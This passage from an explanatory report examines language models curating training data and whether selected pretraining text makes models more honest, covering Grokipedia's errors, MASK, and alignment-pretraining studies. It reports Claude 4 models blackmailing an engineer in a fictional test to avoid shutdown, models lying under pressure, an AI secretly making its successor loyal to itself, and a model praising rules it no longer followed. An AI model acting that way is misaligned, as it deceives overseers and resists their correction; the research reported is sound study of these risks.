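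The reviewers accepted only one of the three laboratory test results, considered another uncertain, and rejected the third, which was for a protein called YciO. YciO was supposed to do the same job as its relative TsaC. It did carry out the reaction in a test tube, but its activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's, and earlier experiments had shown that it can't replace TsaC in a living cell. Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that the review began because de Crécy-Lagard had studied these proteins more than a decade earlier and recognised the mistake.

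Proteins that nobody has characterised are the hardest cases, and DeepECTransformer used only sequences. A language model that can search databases could make some of the same checks. In *LLM Agent Based Protein Function Prediction*, Zhapa-Camacho, Mashkova and colleagues let a language model adjust another program's predictions after looking up, among other things, which functions are impossible in the protein's species. Their method had the best score on one standard measure for two of the three branches of the Gene Ontology, but a method without a language model did better on two other measures.

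### Scoring, checking and rewriting web pages

A language model that scores a page for quality is given only that page, so it can recognise a false statement only if the statement conflicts with what the model learned in training or with something else on the page.

Fact-checking requires several more steps. A program splits the document into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one and uses a model to judge whether the evidence supports it. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested one such program, SAFE, on about 16,000 claims from chatbots' answers. It agreed with human raters on 72% of them. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. A current model should do better than the version of GPT-3.5 that SAFE used, but a search may find no evidence about some claims on an obscure web page.

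Language models can rewrite pages in new forms, such as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers, and training on these rewrites can considerably improve a model's recall of facts. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, reported in 2025 that an early version of that model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Training on text rewritten around individual facts also raised the SimpleQA scores of other models. These gains come from presenting the same facts in more ways, so they do not show that a model can find and correct false ones.

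A rewrite can also add mistakes. RNAcentral, a database of RNA molecules, uses GPT-4 to summarise papers and compare each summary with the sentences it came from. Wood and colleagues report that about 85% of the summaries passed on the first attempt and 97% after up to four rewrites. If 3% of the documents in a corpus of 1.5 billion failed such a check, 45 million would need further attention. A summary that passes can still be false, since the check only compares it with its source and the model may overlook its own errors.

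### Grok and the "corpus of human knowledge"

On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the next version of Grok, his company xAI's language model, would rewrite all human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors (Ngo, 2025, *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*). xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage".

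That September, Musk said Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). Grok would do the same with books and other websites, according to Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*.

Critics objected mainly to who would decide what counts as an error. The AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Particle.news' *Elon Musk Plans AI-Driven Rewrite of Human Knowledge*. Musk had also asked users of X to supply "divisive facts" for Grok's training. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the change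 was unauthorised and reversed it. The plan would give a single company the kind of authority that Evans and colleagues had feared political interests could capture.

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025. It had about 885,000 articles at first and more than six million by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. Grok started many of them from Wikipedia's text, so Grokipedia offers a rough test of the method.

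In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) compared the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself. Wikipedia's had 700 words and no errors. Grokipedia's borrowed heavily from it and added details from other websites. It ran to 5,600 words and contained 32 errors, although it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Grok seemed to have invented only seven of the errors. Another Grokipedia article merged Adair, a journalist, with a baseball player of the same name. This is one person's experience, and Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding information that Wikipedia lacks. But the example shows how a model can make an accurate page less accurate.

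Nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on blacklisted sources, compared with 2% on Wikipedia, according to an analysis quoted by DiResta in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. DiResta and Robertson found no sign that any Grokipedia article had changed between 24 April 2026 and their report in August, while about 13,000 suggested edits waited for a decision. Updates resumed in late September. By one count from March, other AI systems had cited Grokipedia roughly 356,000 times, so its errors can reach people who never visit it.

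xAI does not appear to have published a comparison of Grok trained on rewritten text with Grok trained on the originals. Whether the plan would have made the model more truthful is therefore unknown.

### The price of a machine reading

At $1 per million tokens, a language model could read a 15-trillion-token corpus once and make a quick judgement of each page for about $15 million, compared with about $330 billion for expert curation. Developers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. At $5 per million tokens written, rewriting every page at full length would add $75 million.

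Checking claims costs more still, because the model has to read evidence as well as the page. Suppose an article of 10,000 tokens makes 100 claims that someone could check, and the model reads 5,000 tokens of search results for each:

100 × 5,000 = 500,000 tokens per article

This is 50 times the length of the article, so checking the whole corpus would cost about $750 million. The 150 billion searches required would cost another $750 million at half a cent each. A developer could save money by checking a repeated claim only once, but would then rely on that one verdict for every page that makes the claim.

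Having a person check every document would raise the cost far more. Machine assistance cut the time spent on microRNA annotations by 80%. If it cut Karp's cost of $219 per article by the same proportion, the total would still be about $66 billion. A developer therefore has to let a model make nearly all the decisions without review.

### Errors that pass to the next model

A model that curates text for its successor can pass on its own mistakes. In the tower example, 60 of 100 pages copied the same wrong height, so a model trained on those pages will usually give that height. If the developer then asks it to correct the pages from memory, it will tend to change the 40 correct ones. Even if each generation changes only half of the remaining correct pages, their number falls from 40 to 20, then 10, then 5.

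The same procedure would have removed errors if most of the pages had been right. Curation from memory therefore strengthens whatever the model already treats as true. Unlike model collapse, this may not look like a decline, because the new corpus may be well written and more consistent than the old one, and the next model may do better on most questions. But that model may also become more confident in a few false answers.

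Language models may be especially likely to mistake recent corrections for errors. Wood and colleagues note that outdated findings persist in language models because older papers often outnumber newer ones. For years, for example, biologists considered the human protein STK19 a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. A 2024 study found that it has no such activity and helps repair DNA. A model trained mainly on the older papers might mark the 2024 study as wrong.

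Asking a second model to check the first helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misjudges 10% of claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1%. If they learned from the same web pages and make mostly the same errors, both could be wrong about 8%, and their agreement would make those errors look well supported. Searching for outside evidence is a better safeguard, provided the search does not return copies of the same pages.

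### Auditing by sample

Experts can't review every decision, but they can check a random sample. The sample has to come from the original corpus and include pages that the model deleted, changed and left alone, because the finished corpus doesn't contain the true pages that the model deleted. Experts should also look at the evidence before they see the model's decision, which might sway them. Experience matters too, since more experienced editors were better at spotting flaws when they reviewed definitions that a language model had written for biological vocabularies.

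If experts check n randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If they checked 3,000 decisions and found no errors, that limit would be about 0.1%. At $219 each, the checks would cost about $660,000, a small addition to the $15 million cost of the reading.

A random sample can still miss a harmful error that affects few pages. If the model makes a particular mistake in one decision out of 100,000, the chance that it appears in a sample of 3,000 is only about 3%:

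1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

To find such errors, software can group identical changes and send the most frequent ones to experts. If the model has replaced one date with another on 10,000 pages, an expert needs to check that change only once. Counting repeated labels exposed many of DeepECTransformer's errors in the same way.

A developer can also plant pages on questions that experts have settled, including some where new evidence overturned the accepted view, as it did for SIRT5. The developer should report separately how often the model rejects true claims and how often it accepts false ones, because a model that rejects nearly everything unfamiliar would catch most false claims but would also remove new discoveries.

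None of these checks measures what the next model learns. A developer could measure this by training two small models, one on a sample of the original pages and one on the curated version, and asking both the questions that the curating model gets wrong. If the model trained on the curated version gives the curating model's wrong answers more often than the other does, the curation is passing errors on. An average over all questions could hide this, because the curated text may improve many other answers.

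Experts can trace an inherited error only if the developer keeps the original pages and a reliable record of every change. After a mass rewrite in March 2026, Grokipedia's public log began listing many accepted edits as rejected, even when the edits were still in the articles.

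## Whether selected training text makes models more honest and better behaved

More accurate training text would not stop a model from repeating a myth to please a user if the model can already identify the myth as false. Several research groups have instead selected text for what it teaches about conduct and measured how the resulting models behave.

### Testing honesty separately from accuracy

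MASK, a 2025 benchmark, compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure. For example, a tester might ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, then ask again after telling the model that it works for a travel agency that advertises the wall as visible from there. A model that answers "no" and then "yes" is dishonest, while one that answers "yes" both times is honest but wrong. MASK has more than 1,500 examples, and even leading models readily lied under pressure, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

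MASK checks only one statement in each scenario. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something else in the same reply, so the benchmark counts some deceptive answers as honest. This matters less when researchers compare two models, since the difference between them will probably still show in their scores.

A developer could therefore train two models on different text and compare their MASK scores. None of the pretraining experiments described below did so. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) used MASK, but on models fine-tuned on misaligned examples. The pretraining studies measured conduct, such as whether a model helps with harmful requests, writes offensive text or chooses an unethical action.

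### Why the text might matter

To predict a story about a swindler, a model has to learn how swindlers talk and act. It learns many characters this way during pretraining, including the AI systems of science fiction. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. If that later training doesn't cover a situation, the model may do what its pretraining text suggests an AI system would do.

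Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this explains why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The models' later training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act on its own. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect the behaviour came from science fiction, but they have not traced it to particular texts. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) similarly suggests that emails from the fraudulent energy company Enron, which make up about 0.16% of The Pile, could make a model more deceptive, but it does not test this.

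Post-training could also make the choice of pretraining text unimportant, because it comes last and trains the model's behavior directly. Most of GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA came from post-training.

### Deleting harmful pages or rewriting them

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of handling harmful web pages. Language models rated pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then trained all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests.

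The models began to differ when the researchers trained them a little more on school mathematics problems. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even though the problems are harmless. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with afterward.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
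| Pages rated 0, plus rewritten versions of those rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| As above, plus dialogues that refuse requests based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| As above, plus moral lessons based on the worst pages | 20.0% |
| As above, plus warning tags | about 8% |

The rewritten pages keep the facts and add context. For example, a caption for a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Some of Swiss-Prot's CAUTION notes similarly keep a discredited claim and explain what is wrong with it.

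The method in the last row combines a form of conditional training with a change in how the model generates text. During pretraining, a program scattered a special token through harmful passages. When the model later generates text, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations that the token is most likely to follow. Introducing the token only after pretraining left compliance at about 30%.

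Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on safe pages never learns how to respond to harmful ones. Their follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It compared models that received the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons from the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Before any later training, the model that never received them was the least safe. It also answered 6.0% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that received them from the start. Their average scores across seven benchmarks were much closer, at 36.1% and 37.2%, so the main loss was in factual recall.

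The two studies share several researchers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an outside study, reported less favourable results for models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones, and they could still misbehave when prompts contained examples of bad answers.

### How the text portrays AI systems

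In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn how to behave from descriptions of other AI systems. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents imitated forms such as news reports, research papers and science fiction.

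The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the current system's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

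| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Choosing at random between two actions would give 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% may mean that the models had no clear preference. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. The models also only had to choose between two actions, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

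After the same later training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given bad examples also did better at this stage than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily target a bad behaviour that a model has learned clearly.

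Training on the good examples lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when they were added. When they were included throughout pretraining, the score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, dropped from 66% to 55%. Adding them only in a final stage of one billion tokens improved conduct nearly as much and lowered PIQA only to 63%, but it also lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%.

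### When toxic text makes correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found direct evidence that training on bad text can make a model easier to correct later. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried to make each model less toxic.

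One method, steering, works while the model writes, shifting its internal state away from the direction that represents toxicity. Another, preference training, shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to the same set of prompts.

| Pretraining text | No correction | Weak steering | Strong steering | Preference training |
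|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web text | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic at first but much less toxic after correction. Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each one as a direction in its internal state, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j, where v is a direction of length one:

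entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

An entanglement value of zero means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of one means it lies along the same line as another. If toxicity overlaps with medical terms for body parts, for example, steering the model away from toxicity also damages its medical writing. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, adding more examples of a rare pattern made that pattern less entangled. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity more accurately from the internal states of language models trained on 4chan posts.

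Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because it barely affected how well either model predicted ordinary text. Strong steering worsened the 4chan model's predictions more than the other model's. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan supplied more than 10% of the training text.

The best share of toxic text for a commercial model could be very different. Larger models have more dimensions, so their concepts may overlap less. Li and colleagues also trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and their starting text had been cleaned, whereas a typical web corpus may already contain enough toxic text for a model to learn the concept.

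The study didn't test dishonesty, but in an artificial experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, a model learned to separate true examples from false ones only if its training text contained some of each. A model might likewise need to read about lies before later training can teach it not to tell them, but researchers haven't yet tested this with honesty scores.

### Removing knowledge

Deletion worked much better in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge rather than change conduct. They used a list of keywords to filter out text related to a narrow area of hazardous biology, and in some versions a classifier reviewed the flagged documents. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text, replacing what they had removed to keep the total amount the same.

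The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subject, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. This ignorance lasted through up to 300 million tokens of retraining on the subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They were also well behind the best models of their size, so a small loss in more advanced skills could have gone unnoticed.

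The researchers also tried adding deliberately false documents about the subject. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous knowledge test.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment, filtering weapons information out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a 33% drop in accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to guessing, with useful abilities preserved. Anthropic has since cautioned that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

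O'Brien and colleagues suggest why deleting documents removed knowledge but did not reliably improve conduct. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can find most of those documents. A model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request from almost any kind of text, because neither requires special facts. If they are right, deleting dishonest pages would probably do little for honesty, because lying requires no special facts either.

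### What survives later training

Two models can behave alike and still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with one billion parameters and ended each copy's pretraining with a different set of 500 million tokens. After the same instruction training, all six refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. The researchers then applied preference training that was not aimed at safety. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had finished on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy that had finished on safety text.

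The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. General prose about values and how AI should behave gave little or no protection. The safety text had to come last in training, and its effect almost disappeared when it was tiny relative to the earlier training text. The original 500 million tokens of safety text were about 1% of the text the model had already trained on. For a 15-trillion-token corpus, 1% would be 150 billion tokens.

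Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits persist in Anthropic's models. After pretraining, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate in the fictional test fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target that situation. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that the techniques would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

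A more controlled test gave a less encouraging result. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when this costs more. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter was also the cheapest option. When the charter later conflicted with the cheapest option, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

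The researchers repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that they favored the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still endorsed the charter about as often as before and expressed a preference for rules over profit. A developer who had only asked the model about its values would have missed the change in behavior.

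These findings fit together if pretraining text mainly affects situations that later training leaves open. The later safety training in *Alignment Pretraining* dealt mostly with users' harmful requests and little with AI systems that deceive people or seek power, so it did little to counteract the earlier documents. Baines and colleagues, by contrast, added examples that directly contradicted such documents. But even where later training leaves a situation open, pretraining text doesn't reliably determine what the model does. When the worked examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter.

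It is unclear whether pretraining effects last longer in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a preference in models of several sizes and then gave them the same instruction training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting instead that pretraining has a stronger influence on larger models.

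### Who decides what good conduct is

In each of these studies, someone had to define good behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, GPT-4o-mini judged what was harmful by following the researchers' scoring instructions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Claude Opus 4.5 used texts on AI safety to write the test questions, including the aligned and misaligned choices. Anthropic used its own constitution. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the same kind of training to the treatment of animals, on which people disagree deeply. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their method could instil harmful values as well as good ones, and leave the choice of values open.

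Developers disclose little about how they filter training data. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The description doesn't specify which kinds of conduct, if any, the classifiers screened out. OpenAI was a little more specific about an open model in 2025, saying it had filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

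Swiss-Prot's curators can often agree because they share rules about evidence. When papers on SIRT5 conflicted, new experiments showed which account was right. An experiment can also show that a certain text makes a model refuse more requests, but not how many it should refuse. If a user asks how to pick a lock, one rater may assume the user is locked out of their home and another may assume the user is a burglar, and both may understand the facts. Training raters would make them apply a policy more consistently, but it wouldn't show that the policy is right.

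Developers can still borrow some of the curators' procedures. They could publish their rating instructions, have people from different countries and political traditions rate the same pages independently, and report where the raters disagree. They could also record which rule led to each deletion or rewrite, so they can reverse the decision for the next model if the rule changes.
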